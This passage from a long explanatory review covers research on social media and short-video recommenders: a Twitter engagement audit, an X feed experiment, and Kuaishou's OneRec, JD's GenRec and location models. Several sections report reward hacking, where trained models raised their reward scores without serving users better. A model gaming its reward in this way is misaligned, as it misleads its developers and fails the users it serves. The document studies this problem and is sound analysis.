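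The model keeps Maria's tastes fixed, so it describes regret but not changes in her preferences. It also treats what she prefers on reflection as what she really prefers.

### An audit of 806 Twitter users

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they wanted or only what they reacted to. In February 2023 they recruited American adults through CloudResearch Connect, a website for paid online tasks. Participants had to use the Chrome browser, follow at least 50 accounts and use Twitter at least a few times a week. The study ran in four waves, and 806 people completed it a total of 1,730 times, for $10 each time.

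Participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their engagement-ranked timeline while an overlay hid the tweets from view. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. On average, 2.35 tweets appeared in both sets. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, with the two sets mixed in random order.

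Participants rated how angry, anxious, happy and sad the tweet's author seemed, and how much of each emotion they felt themselves, on a scale from "not at all" to "extremely". If a tweet was about a political or social issue, they also said which way it leaned, whether it expressed anger, frustration or hostility towards the other side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about people on the left and right. Finally, they said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it, answering yes, no or indifferent.

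| Average answer | Chronological | Engagement-ranked | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's anger (0 to 4) | 0.352 | 0.545 | +0.47 |
| Reader's anger (0 to 4) | 0.306 | 0.412 | +0.27 |
| Tweets hostile to the other side | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 |
| Reader's feeling about political opponents (−2 to 2) | −0.108 | −0.147 | −0.17 |
| Wants tweets like this, all tweets (−1 to 1) | 0.507 | 0.526 | +0.06 |
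| Wants tweets like this, political tweets only (−1 to 1) | 0.519 | 0.465 | −0.18 |

All six differences remain statistically significant after a correction for the 26 outcomes the researchers tested. The last column makes some of them look larger than they are because it divides by how much participants' averages varied, and averages over ten tweets vary less than single tweets. The ranking added about one hostile tweet in every 32. Anger rose most among political tweets, whose authors were 0.75 standard deviations angrier than in the chronological timeline.

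Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked timeline. By that measure users preferred it, but when asked about individual tweets, they only slightly preferred the ranked timeline's selection, and they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological timeline. Readers also reported more of all four emotions the study measured, including happiness and anger. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranking to make readers happier and less angry, on the theory that platforms keep changes that bring people back.

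The researchers also had GPT-4 judge the tweets' emotions, political leaning and hostility. This gave similar results, so the participants' own politics probably didn't produce the original results. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall. Of the participants, 53% were under 35 and 56% were Democrats, compared with 33% and 43% of Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. The questions about political opponents also measured only participants' immediate reactions to a tweet, which may not last.

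### A timeline built from stated preferences

Milli and colleagues then used the survey answers to build a third timeline. They scored each of a participant's roughly twenty tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", kept the ten with the highest scores, and broke ties at random. The tweets in this timeline expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness, than those in the engagement-ranked one. The timeline was also less partisan and contained fewer hostile tweets.

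However, it achieved this almost entirely by dropping tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Readers also did not feel significantly better about their opponents than they did with the engagement-ranked timeline.

The tie-break mattered because a scale with three values produces many ties. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the timeline had much less hostile content than either of the others, without showing people more of their own side. In an earlier Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, which defined groups by race or religion instead of politics, ranking by stated preference reduced the share of posts from people's own group. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side on reflection as well as on impulse.

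The simulation could choose from only about twenty tweets per person, half of which had been selected for engagement. People might have welcomed polite tweets from opponents if there had been any. The simulation also used each participant's actual answers, whereas a platform would have to predict them for almost every post. Such predictions can be weak, so a live version would probably improve timelines by much less.

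### Twenty young adults curate a feed

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) asked people to build a whole feed instead of rating single posts. The study recruited Americans aged 18 to 24 in October and December 2024 through Prolific, another site for paid research. Of the 48 people who began the survey, 20 were in the final sample.

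Survey participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react instinctively. They then saw eight other posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. Participants engaged with unreliable sources about as much as with reliable ones, but gave significantly more coins to the reliable ones.

In an hour-long interview, each participant then chose one of three fictional users, such as an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative, and arranged a feed for that person from 15 posts. Kim and colleagues compared this feed with one that ranked the same posts by their engagement on Facebook. They measured how similar the two rankings were using rank-biased overlap, which gives the most weight to the top places.

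Participants' curated feeds resembled the engagement-maximising feed less than randomly generated feeds did, by 0.67 standard deviations. If participants had ignored popularity, their feeds should have resembled it about as much as the random ones did, so they were in effect moving popular posts down. Reliable sources filled the top places.

This is weaker evidence of a conflict within people than it appears. The comparison is between what twenty participants thought a fictional person should read and what Facebook's users at large had reacted to. The coin task compares each participant's own reactions and wishes, but a visible timer hurried only the reactions. Kim and colleagues also excluded four people who showed no gap, because they wanted to study how people explain it, so the study can't be used to estimate how common the gap is.

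Four of the twenty ended up with feeds much like the engagement-maximising one. Two did so on purpose, because they imagined themselves running a social media company. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but did not know which sources to trust.

Unlike the timelines in the Twitter simulation, the curated feeds mixed left-wing and right-wing posts about as much as the engagement-maximising feed did. But the researchers had balanced the 15 posts in advance, and people may find it easier to choose opposing views for a fictional teenager than to read such views themselves.

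### Are stated preferences idealised?

One objection to relying on surveys is that people describe the reader they would like to be. They may tell researchers they want accuracy and balance, then choose gossip when they are alone with their phones. If so, clicks are better evidence of what they want, and they would not read a feed that followed their survey answers.

As precautions, Kim and colleagues never asked participants whether they wanted "divisive content", and gave them only ten coins so that they had to choose. They also hoped that curating for a fictional person would relieve participants of the need to look good. This may have had the opposite effect, since people choosing for someone else have more reason to think about what is proper. Kim and colleagues concede that participants might reason differently about their own feeds. They also accept that nobody may be able to establish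 someone's true preferences, but argue that answers given with time to think come closer than quick reactions do.

The Twitter audit provides better evidence that participants were fairly candid when they rated real tweets from their own timelines. They preferred their own side's tweets and kept about as many of the attacks on their opponents. People trying to impress a researcher would presumably have asked for more opposing views and rejected the attacks. The results also mean that giving people what they say they want will not necessarily make politics less hostile.

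Another option is to look for behaviour that involves more thought. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so return visits are better evidence of value than the length of a session. Milli and colleagues cite a recommender by Agarwal and colleagues that uses this idea. This approach doesn't need a survey, so users can't give answers that make them look good. But people also come back out of habit, and a platform has to wait days or weeks for the evidence.

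Clicks and survey answers are inaccurate measures of what users want for different reasons, so using both should usually work better than using either alone. Milli and colleagues recommend balancing the two.

### Switching the ranked feed on and off

Following an account is another fairly deliberate choice, so Milli and colleagues used the chronological timeline as their baseline. They acknowledged that people often discover the accounts they follow through the ranked timeline, so the ranking also shapes the baseline over time.

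Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in a later experiment, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They recruited American X users through the polling company YouGov in the summer of 2023 and paid them to use either the ranked or the chronological feed, chosen at random, for about seven weeks. The main sample was the 4,965 people who completed the final survey. Before the experiment, 76% had used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so they could test both turning the ranking on and turning it off.

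Turning on the algorithmic feed moved people's opinions to the right. Those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, than those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. An index of all the questions on policy and current events rose by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move the median person to about the 55th percentile. Engagement also rose, by 0.14 standard deviations. Party loyalty, hostility between the parties and well-being did not measurably change.

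Turning the ranking off did not move opinions back. The same index changed by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. A small sample can't explain the lack of change, because this part of the experiment had three times as many people as the other.

The accounts people followed may explain this. A browser extension collected the first 100 posts from both the chronological and ranked feeds for several hundred participants. The ranked feed contained about 20% more conservative posts, 3% more liberal posts and 27% more posts from political activists than the chronological one, but 58% fewer from news organisations. People who switched to the ranked feed started following more conservative activists. By the end, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

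Going back to the chronological feed would therefore not have restored what they used to see. Most long-standing users of the ranked feed had presumably already followed such accounts, so they kept seeing their posts when the researchers switched the ranking off. Gauthier and colleagues think this may also explain why the experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election, which only switched the ranking off, found no effect on attitudes.

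This explanation is plausible but not certain. The researchers could check which accounts people followed for only 556 of those who had started on the chronological feed. Of those who switched, 11.7% followed a conservative account, against 8.0% of those who stayed, a difference of about ten people. The experiment also didn't randomly assign which accounts people followed, so it can't show how much of the change in opinion came from following them. People who had chosen the chronological feed were also older and better educated, and used X more for news. Adjusting for these differences did not remove the asymmetry, but these people may also have differed in ways that nobody measured, such as a wish for control.

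The direction of the effect probably depends on the platform and the year. Democrats' views hardly changed, although the sample was too small to compare the parties reliably. In a separate experiment, re-ranking X posts through a browser extension also changed party hostility.

The results show that switching on a ranked feed can change political opinions within weeks. This isn't enough to conclude that X manipulated anyone, because posts can persuade people in ordinary ways. To judge whether there was manipulation, we would need to know whether participants realised that the ranking favoured one side, and whether they would have minded.

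### X's ranking in 2026

X has since replaced the system that both studies measured, which in 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement. X released the new code in January 2026, and its owner, Elon Musk, promised monthly updates with notes on the changes, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*.

According to *x algorithm*, the documentation for the May version, a component called Thunder supplies the feed with recent posts from accounts the user follows, while another, Phoenix, searches the rest of the platform. A transformer derived from Grok, the language model made by Musk's company xAI, then ranks both sets together. The system also loads information about the user, including followed topics, mutual follows, IP address and a record of posts already shown. The feed also includes suggestions of accounts to follow, which matters if the ranking's effects persist through the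 accounts users follow.

On 13 August, X published the weights it actually uses, which Antipov considers far more informative than the earlier releases. The same release included the filters for problematic content, as Pensler also reports in *Auf GitHub*. Of the signals that X weights, the "not interested" button comes closest to a stated preference, but people seldom use it or other forms of explicit feedback.

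None of this shows whether the feed still favours angry or conservative posts. A model trained on engagement can favour one side even if its code never mentions politics, and Li and Gao's simulation suggests that the new weights alone would hardly change the order of posts. To find out, someone would have to repeat the audit with real accounts. It is also unclear whether X runs the code it publishes. In July 2026, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026), Musk promised to release X's entire codebase after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to check that it matches the live system.

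## Kuaishou's OneRec: reinforcement learning on a learned preference score

X's engineers still decide how much a reply counts relative to a like. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform with about 400 million daily users, has tried to replace such decisions with a neural network. Its recommender, OneRec, learns a single "preference score" from users' behaviour and is then trained by reinforcement learning to recommend videos that score highly. Kuaishou has published much of the method and its test results, including some unflattering ones.

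### Writing the code of the next video

Kuaishou's older recommender searched for candidates and ranked them in the usual way, combining its predictions with a formula. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Pantheon*, give a simplified example, in which *c*, *l* and *e* are the predicted chances of a click, a long view and an "effective" view:

Score = (1 + *c*)ᵅ × (1 + *l*)ᵝ + γ*e* + …

Software can search for good values of α, β and γ, but engineers first have to define "good". In the example, they give accuracy on long views a weight of 5 and accuracy on clicks a weight of 2. Kuaishou had revised its real formula for several years, and each revision took expert judgement and many A/B tests.

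OneRec replaces the search and the ranking with one model that writes recommendations much as a chatbot writes text, an approach called generative recommendation. A model can't have a separate word for each of several billion videos, so Kuaishou gives each video a short code, called a semantic ID. In the method described in the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), software turns a video's caption, speech, on-screen text, cover and five of its frames into lists of numbers, and adjusts these so that videos that appeal to the same people end up close together. A clustering program sorts the videos into 8,192 groups. It then takes the difference between each video's numbers and the centre of its group, sorts these differences into another 8,192 groups, and repeats the step once more. The three group numbers form the video's code. The first number is the broadest, so two cooking videos might share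 it and differ in the other two.

To make a recommendation, the model reads the user's age and gender, their last 20 videos, 256 videos they engaged with strongly, and a summary of up to 100,000 older ones. It then generates 512 candidate codes, writing the three numbers of each code in order, and the system looks up the matching videos. Kuaishou says OneRec costs 10.6% as much to run as the old pipeline, which used over half of its computing resources to move and store data.

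### Learning from what people watched

Training starts with next-item prediction. Given a user's history, the model is trained to assign a higher probability to the code of the video the user was shown next. Kuaishou collects about 18 billion such examples a day, and the main model needed about 100 billion examples.

These examples record what the old recommender showed, so a model that learned them perfectly would only reproduce its selections. Kuaishou therefore continues the training on live data and leaves out the half of viewing sessions with the shortest playing time. This already equates a good session with a long one. An evening that Maria spends watching car-park arguments will probably stay in the data, while a session in which she watches a single recipe and leaves to cook it may not.

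Reinforcement learning runs alongside this step. The model generates 512 videos for each of a random 1% of the users in the filtered data, and a reward model gives every video a preference score, or P-Score.

### What the P-Score measures

The network behind the P-Score has a branch for each of several behaviours, including clicking on a video, viewing it, viewing it for a long time and liking it. A final layer combines the branches with information about the user and the video, and outputs one number, *p*, between 0 and 1. Training compares this number with all the behaviours at once. Let *y*ₖ be 1 if the user did behaviour *k* and 0 if not, and let *w*ₖ be the weight of that behaviour. The error that training reduces is

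L = −Σ *w*ₖ[*y*ₖ log *p* + (1 − *y*ₖ) log(1 − *p*)]

The OneRec team prefers a learned score to a hand-set formula because hand-set weights are hard to tune, are the same for all users and often improve one objective at the expense of another. They argue that a network can adjust the score for one user without making other people's recommendations worse. Cao and colleagues, whose method the team adopted, add that the network can use everything the ranking model has computed about a video, whereas a formula uses only a few probabilities.

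But the weights are still there, inside the error. Suppose a user would do behaviour *k* with probability *q*ₖ. The value of *p* that makes the expected error smallest is then

*p* = Σ *w*ₖ*q*ₖ / Σ *w*ₖ

This is the weighted sum that older recommenders use, divided by a constant. With a weight of 1 for a like and 5 for a comment, Post A from the first section would get a P-Score of 0.25/6, or 0.042, and Post B would get 0.20/6, or 0.033, so A would still rank first. A perfectly trained P-Score would therefore rank items exactly as a sum of perfect predictions does when its hand-set weights are the same for every user. Any advantage over such a sum has to come from better predictions, not from a new account of what people prefer.

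The team adjusts the weights until the score gets better at predicting every behaviour. Cao and colleagues automate the search and aim for a Pareto-optimal result, one where no objective can improve without another getting worse. Many results meet that condition, so somebody still has to choose, for example, between one that favours clicks and one that favours long views. The OneRec team does not report the weights it chose.

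### Beating the other candidates

The reinforcement learning compares the videos generated for one user with each other. If video *i* has P-Score *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model generates four videos for Maria instead of 512. Their mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.15.

| Video | P-Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
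| Argument in a car park | 0.50 | +1.67 |
| Cooking lesson | 0.20 | −0.33 |
| Football highlights | 0.20 | −0.33 |
| Jazz concert | 0.10 | −1.00 |

Training makes the argument more probable and the other three videos less probable. To keep training stable, the method limits how much any one video can change the model.

Only the relative scores matter. If all four were a tenth as high, the advantages would be the same, so the training favours the best candidate in a dull group as strongly as the best in an excellent one. The candidates also don't include an option to stop, so the model can't learn that Maria would rather go to bed.

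### Codes without videos

A code has three numbers, each with 8,192 possible values. That allows about 550 billion codes, far more than Kuaishou has videos. Next-item training had taught the model to avoid most of the invalid codes, which match no video. Reinforcement learning undid much of this, and soon over half of the codes the model generated were invalid.

The team attributes the problem to a "squeezing effect". When training lowers the probability of a video with a negative advantage, most of the lost probability moves to the output that was already most likely. The probabilities of some other real videos also shrink, until they are almost as low as those of codes that match no video.

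Kuaishou addressed this by adding a second reward, for format. Out of 128 generated codes, the system picks five, gives those that belong to a real video an advantage of 1, and ignores the invalid ones, because punishing them would cause more squeezing. When the team picked the five most probable codes, these quickly became 100% valid, but the valid share of all 128 rose for a while and then fell, because the model had learned to produce valid codes only among those the system checked. Picking five at random brought the overall share to 95%. The format reward also increased the time people spent in the app by 0.13%.

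This failure was easy to find because a program can look up whether a code exists, but it has no similar way to check whether Maria will be glad she watched a video.

### Preference pairs in the first version

OneRec originally learned preferences through direct preference optimisation (DPO), a technique from language models (Deng, Wang and colleagues, *OneRec*, February 2025). DPO trains on pairs of outputs in which one is marked as better, usually by a person. A feed shows each user only one list at a time, so users can't compare two. Deng and colleagues instead had the model generate 128 lists of videos for a user. A reward model scored the lists on predicted watch time, views, follows and likes. They then paired the highest-scoring list with the lowest, so no user chose between the two.

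For a winning list *a* and a losing list *b*, DPO reduces

L = −log σ(β[log(new(*a*)/old(*a*)) − log(new(*b*)/old(*b*))])

Here "new" and "old" are the probabilities the model gives a list after and before the update, β sets how strongly the training reacts, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With β at 1, an unchanged model has a loss of 0.69. If the model doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the loss falls to 0.22.

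In a live test on 1% of traffic, OneRec raised total watch time by 1.68% compared with Kuaishou's existing system. Without the preference pairs, the increase was 1.21%, so the pairs account for a little over a quarter of the gain. Deng and colleagues acknowledged that the model was weaker on likes and other interactions, although in their offline tests preference training had raised the highest predicted chance of a like from 6.6% to 12.0%. The live result deserves more trust because the reward model that made the offline predictions had also chosen the training pairs, so training on them would be expected to raise its scores.

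### Results on two feeds

By June 2025 the team had switched to the P-Score and reinforcement learning. It tested the new version for a week on 5% of the traffic of two feeds, one in the main Kuaishou app and one in the lighter Kuaishou Lite. One group of users got the model's recommendations directly, while another got only those the reward model had selected as the best.

| Change from the existing system | Kuaishou, model alone | Kuaishou, with reward model picking | Lite, model alone | Lite, with reward model picking |
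|---|---|---|---|---|
| App stay time | +0.01% | +0.54% | +0.06% | +1.24% |
| Watch time | +0.07% | +1.98% | +0.05% | +3.28% |
| Likes | −2.00% | +2.43% | −2.64% | +1.49% |
| Comments | −1.56% | +5.27% | −2.23% | +3.20% |

The gains in stay time of 0.54% and 1.24% come to about 19 and 45 extra seconds per hour of use. Retention, which Kuaishou measures with a seven-day figure called LT7, rose by 0.05% and 0.08%. All four gains exceed the levels Kuaishou regards as statistically significant, which are 0.1% for stay time and 0.01% for LT7. On its own, the trained model only matched the old system on stay time and did worse on likes and comments. The improvement appeared when the reward model selected from its suggestions.

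The comparison also favored OneRec, because at busy times Kuaishou used to answer some requests with leftover recommendations from earlier ones, and OneRec replaced only those. The team also compared OneRec with a group that always got fresh recommendations from the old system. Relative to that group, OneRec raised stay time by 0.20% and 0.55% and LT7 by 0.03% and 0.02%, but likes on Lite fell by 1.71%. More than half of the gain in stay time therefore came from replacing stale recommendations, and that part is little evidence of how well the P-Score captures preference.

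Other experiments in the report show how much the results depend on the reward. In one, the team rewarded only the predicted chance that a user would view a video. Stay time was up to 1.82% higher than under the old system, but people watched about 15% fewer videos. Most of that drop was there before reinforcement learning, which made it slightly worse. The team warned that more viewing time does not necessarily mean better recommendations. Rewarding the P-Score instead raised stay time by 0.26% on the main feed and 0.22% on Lite, compared with the same model without that reward, and slightly increased the number of videos people watched.

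In another experiment, a change to the training raised the predicted reward by 5.6% but actual stay time by only 0.04%. The team blamed "slight reward hacking", where a model learns to raise its score without getting better at what the score is supposed to measure. The team also called its reward system "still very rudimentary".

Kuaishou later used OneRec for about a quarter of requests on the two feeds, and it has built a location-aware version, OneLoc, for local services.

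### A reward for the platform's own aims

Kuaishou also adds rewards for what the company wants, such as revenue or exposure for new videos. The team calls this "industrial scenario alignment". Its one worked example concerns the platform's many content farms, which are accounts that repost and recut other people's videos, with uneven quality. Without a filter on the model's output, OneRec showed people far more of these videos than the old system had.

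Kuaishou set a maximum share of the feed, *f*, for content-farm videos. When their share exceeds *f*, the system multiplies their P-Scores by a number α between 0 and 1. Suppose the argument video in Maria's group comes from a content farm and α is 0.5. Its score drops from 0.50 to 0.25, and its advantage drops from 1.67 to 1.15. The advantages of the cooking and football videos rise from −0.33 to +0.23, so training now makes those videos more probable too. In Kuaishou's test, the method cut exposure to content-farm videos by 9.59%, while watch time and stay time held steady.

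Facebook and YouTube had long demoted items by lowering their scores, so the team overstates its case when it presents this kind of control as unavailable in traditional recommenders. OneRec's new feature is that the model learns the demotion in training, so it generates fewer such videos. The case also shows the limits of the P-Score, because Kuaishou disliked some of what a system tuned to "user preference" recommended and corrected it with a number that the company chose.

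### Going back to playing time

Two months later, Kuaishou stopped using the P-Score as the reward in a new version of OneRec. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) gives reward hacking as one reason. The other is that generating and scoring videos took so much computation that the company could do it for only 1% of users. *OneSearch-V2* (2026), which describes a similar system for search, adds that reward models tend to overfit to a narrow part of the logs.

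The new reward comes directly from how long people play a video. Long videos get more watch time whether or not they are good, so the system compares each viewing with the same user's past viewings of videos of similar length. A viewing that lasts longer than 80% of those past viewings scores 0.8. The top-scoring quarter of viewings in each training batch get an advantage of +1, those where the user pressed "dislike" get −1, and the system ignores the rest.

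In a week-long test, stay time rose by a further 0.467% on the main feed and 0.741% on Lite compared with the first OneRec system, and LT7 rose by 0.069% and 0.034%. The team also trained the same model with each reward in turn. On the main feed, stay time rose by nearly the same amount, 0.27% with the reward model and 0.30% with playing time, but comments rose by 15.5% with the reward model and 0.9% with playing time. The engineers' choice of reward therefore affected how much users commented, so both versions can be "aligned with user preferences" about commenting only if those preferences also depend on the reward.

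The team says real feedback avoids reward hacking because it directly reflects what users prefer. Using it does remove the reward model's errors, but it doesn't close the gap between watching a video and being glad to have watched it, which was the problem with YouTube's watch time.

When the new version handled all requests in a separate test, views of newly uploaded videos fell by 44.7% on the main feed and 36.7% on Lite. "Cluster density", apparently a measure of how alike the recommended videos are, rose by 11.7% and 7.9% respectively. The team called these trends concerning.

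### JD's relevance gate

JD.com, a Chinese online retailer, has built a similar system for products, described in *GenRec* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained an open language model to write product codes, then used reinforcement learning with a reward model. They found that the model could earn a decent reward with valid codes that had nothing to do with what the user wanted, so they set the reward to zero unless a separate relevance score passed a small threshold. They also gave any generated product that the user had clicked or bought the highest reward in its group, in case the reward model underrated it.

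Zou and colleagues tested the gate by removing it. The hit rate below is how often the model's top 50 suggestions included the product the user then chose.

| | Hit rate | Reward of top suggestion | Codes without a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 71.9% | 0.103 | 5.0% |
| With the gate | 74.4% | 0.121 | 2.7% |
| Without the gate | 70.2% | 0.107 | 2.0% |

Without the gate, training raised the reward slightly but made the model worse at finding what people chose. Zou and colleagues call this a clear sign of reward hacking. The ungated model also produced the fewest empty codes, so it would have ranked best of the three on a check of format alone.

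In a month-long A/B test, the full system raised clicks by 9.5% and transactions by 8.7% over JD's existing pipeline. The version without reinforcement learning raised them by 8.5% and 7.3%, so the preference training added only about one percentage point to each. Less popular products gained 10% in exposure, unlike new videos at Kuaishou. A purchase costs money and usually takes more thought than a click, so the rise in transactions is better evidence than the rise in clicks that people wanted what they were shown. But people sometimes regret purchases, and the paper gives no figures for returned goods.

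### Is this alignment?

In AI research, aligning a system usually means getting it to do what people intend or value. Kuaishou calls its reinforcement learning "preference alignment", and JD says the aim of its own is alignment with "user satisfaction". But the P-Score predicts engagement, and the reported tests measure time, retention, interactions and sales. Users were not asked in these tests whether they were better off, or even whether they liked what they saw. Maria's wish for more cooking videos affects OneRec only if it shows in her behavior, and the closest thing to a stated preference is the "dislike" button.

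Other developers use the word "preference" as loosely. *HGenPush* (2026), a design for push notifications, notes that training on clicks alone leads to clickbait, so its "preference alignment" rewards what people watch after they click. In *ReAlign*, Yan and Li (2026) combine several kinds of engagement using business weights that people set by hand, and say openly that these weights encode "product-level preferences". *OxygenREC-v2* (2026) lists balancing the weights of competing rewards as an unsolved problem for such systems, so developers still have tuning to do, now on the reward weights.

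Kuaishou's developers have an argument that their measures track satisfaction. They call LT7 a crucial indicator of how people experience the recommendations, and report that playing time correlates closely with it. People who feel an app wastes their evenings can stop opening it. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, return visits are also better evidence of value than long sessions.

The evidence for this is thin. If LT7 reflects how many days people use the app, only about a tenth of the extra time on the main feed came from more days of use. The rest came from longer use on the same days, which could mean that the videos were better or just more moreish. The rise in retention counts in Kuaishou's favour, because in Kleinberg and colleagues' model a feed that is merely more moreish doesn't bring people back more often. But habit can also bring people back, and a one-week test is too short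 to tell whether they will tire of the feed or come to resent it.

Kuaishou could easily find out more by surveying users. Five per cent of its traffic is roughly 20 million people, far more than it would need to detect even a small difference in their answers.

Neither version of OneRec is rewarded much for changing people's tastes. The reward for a video depends on the reaction to that video, so the model gets no extra reward for recommending something today that will make a user easier to please next month. The second version could still change tastes by accident, since it learns partly from reactions to its own recommendations. The team now wants the model to optimise users' long-term value directly, and a model trained that way would be rewarded for any change in taste that kept people watching.

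## Maps, shops and cities: fitting recommendations to local context

OneRec can recommend a clip of people arguing to viewers anywhere in China, but a video promoting a noodle shop is only useful to people who can get there. Recommenders for shops, journeys and local news therefore use people's location, and some also use the time and the weather. This information can improve recommendations, but a platform could also use it to find the moments when people are easiest to sell to. Local context also includes language and politics, where the gravest allegations concern Facebook's ranking in Myanmar and Ethiopia.

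### McDonald's, KFC or Starbucks

Kuaishou labels some videos with the location of a shop, and clicking opens details of the shop and its products. *OneLoc* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the model that chooses which of these videos each user sees. Users who do not let the app access their location do not get the service.

The researchers imagine two people who open the app in the same place because they want a drink. McDonald's, KFC and Starbucks all have videos and branches nearby. The first person has recently liked or shared videos about KFC, but should get the McDonald's video because McDonald's is closer and a few likes don't justify a longer walk. The second should get the Starbucks video, although Starbucks is the farthest away, because they have recently bought from it several times.

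Like OneRec, OneLoc recommends a video by generating its three-number code, or semantic ID. Kuaishou builds OneLoc's codes from the video's content and information about the location, such as its coordinates, brand and category. Two hotpot videos from the same district are therefore more likely to have similar codes than two from different cities.

Location also affects how the model reads a user's history, which consists of up to 256 videos watched, 32 clicked and 10 that led to a purchase. Transformers rely on attention, a calculation of how much each item in a sequence should influence the model's reading of the others. Ordinary attention would only compare the videos. OneLoc adds a second comparison:

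Attention score = similarity of the two videos + similarity of their locations

The model then multiplies the result for each past video by a number between 0 and 2 that depends on the video's location and the user's current location. If Maria opens the app at a railway station, the model could nearly double the influence of the station café videos she has watched and reduce the influence of the beach hotel videos to almost nothing.

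Finally, the model uses information about the user's surroundings. Kuaishou divides the map into blocks and looks up information about the eight blocks around the user's own, such as which brands are there and what sells best. Another attention step weighs this information and turns it into a prompt, which the model uses to start generating the code. Accuracy fell when the researchers used only the user's own block. It fell sharply when they included the neighbouring blocks but replaced the attention step with a simpler way of combining them, probably because much of what surrounds a user is irrelevant.

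In a test on Kuaishou's logs, OneLoc's top five suggestions included the right video 35.7% of the time, compared with 31.4% for the best rival method. With ordinary attention, OneLoc's figure fell to 33.2%.

### Distance and sales value

As with OneRec, OneLoc's first stage of training teaches the model to imitate what the old system showed. A second stage uses two rewards. The one for distance is simple. If *d* is the distance to the shop and *D* is a cut-off, then

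Distance reward = 1/*d* if *d* is at most *D*, and 0 otherwise

With distances in kilometres, a shop 100 metres away scores 10, one at 200 metres scores 5, one at 1 kilometre scores 1 and one at 5 kilometres scores 0.2. The reward therefore differs a lot between shops a short walk away, and much less between shops that people would drive to.

The other reward comes from a model that predicts gross merchandise value, the total value of customers' orders. OneLoc generates several videos for a user, scores them with the two rewards, and pairs the best-scoring video with the worst. It then trains on this preference pair in the same way as the first version of OneRec. Wei and colleagues don't give the formula that combines the two rewards, so it is unclear how much extra distance a given increase in predicted sales can offset.

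Sales value can conflict with what a user is most likely to want. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Maria will buy a 30-yuan bowl of noodles and a 2% chance that she will buy a 300-yuan dinner. The expected sales are 3 yuan for the noodles and 6 yuan for the dinner, so a reward for expected sales favours the dinner even though she is five times as likely to buy the noodles. After training, the live system also scores OneLoc's suggestions by predicted sales before choosing which to show.

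Wei and colleagues openly treat sales as a business objective. But they also say the system bases its recommendations on users' preferences and the distance of the stores, and that description omits sales.

They tested OneLoc for a week on 10% of the traffic, against Kuaishou's existing system.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Sales value | +21.016% |
| Orders | +17.891% |
| Paying users | +18.585% |
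| New paying users | +23.027% |

These figures suggest that OneLoc did not raise sales mainly by pushing expensive products. The average order grew by only 2.7% (the rise in sales divided by the rise in orders, 1.21016/1.17891), and orders per buyer fell by 0.6%, so nearly all the extra money came from more people buying something. These are averages, though, and existing customers may have spent more while new ones made small purchases.

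The test also compared two whole systems, so it can't isolate the effect of the sales reward. In offline tests, removing that reward lowered sales value and also made OneLoc worse at finding the right video, which suggests that the reward usually matched what people went on to do. That is some evidence against a serious conflict of interest, but the paper has no figures on refunds, repeat business or satisfaction.

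### Guessing where someone is about to go

Amap, Alibaba's navigation app, suggests a destination on a home page card before the user types anything. *Guess Where You Go* (Zhai, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the model behind the card, Gwhere, which the team made by retraining Alibaba's language model Qwen.

Each place has a short code based on its description, photographs, position and visitors. To teach Qwen what the codes mean, the team wrote sentences that pair them with places, such as a statement that a certain code stands for the Temple of Heaven Park, a scenic spot in Beijing. Other training texts narrate people's movements. In one, a user goes to work at seven on a weekday morning, searches for a restaurant at six in the evening and navigates home at nine.

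When someone opens the app, the system writes a prompt containing the user's profile, recent visits and current location, along with the time and the weather, and the model outputs the code of a place. The team wanted to avoid suggestions people would find absurd, such as outdoor attractions on a rainy day.

The last stage of training uses records of which suggestions people clicked. A click is fairly good evidence that a suggestion was relevant, but not clicking is weak evidence of dislike. The user may not have looked at the card, it may have loaded too slowly, or the user may have been hurrying to find a hospital when the map suggested an excellent restaurant.

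Amap's records also lack the pairs needed for preference-pair training, so the team started from Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which needs only a label of good or bad for each output. But the standard version treated every place a user didn't click as one they disliked, and long training could make even the clicked places less probable.

The team's version corrects both. Let "old" and "new" be the probabilities the model gives a place before and after an update, let *r* = log(new/old), and let *z* measure how far the model's answers as a whole have moved. With the published settings, the losses are

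Clicked place: L = 1 − σ(0.1(*r* − *z*)) + 0.3 × max(0, −*r*)

Missed place, if *r* is above 0: L = 1 − σ(0.1(*z* − *r*))

Missed place, if *r* is 0 or below: no update

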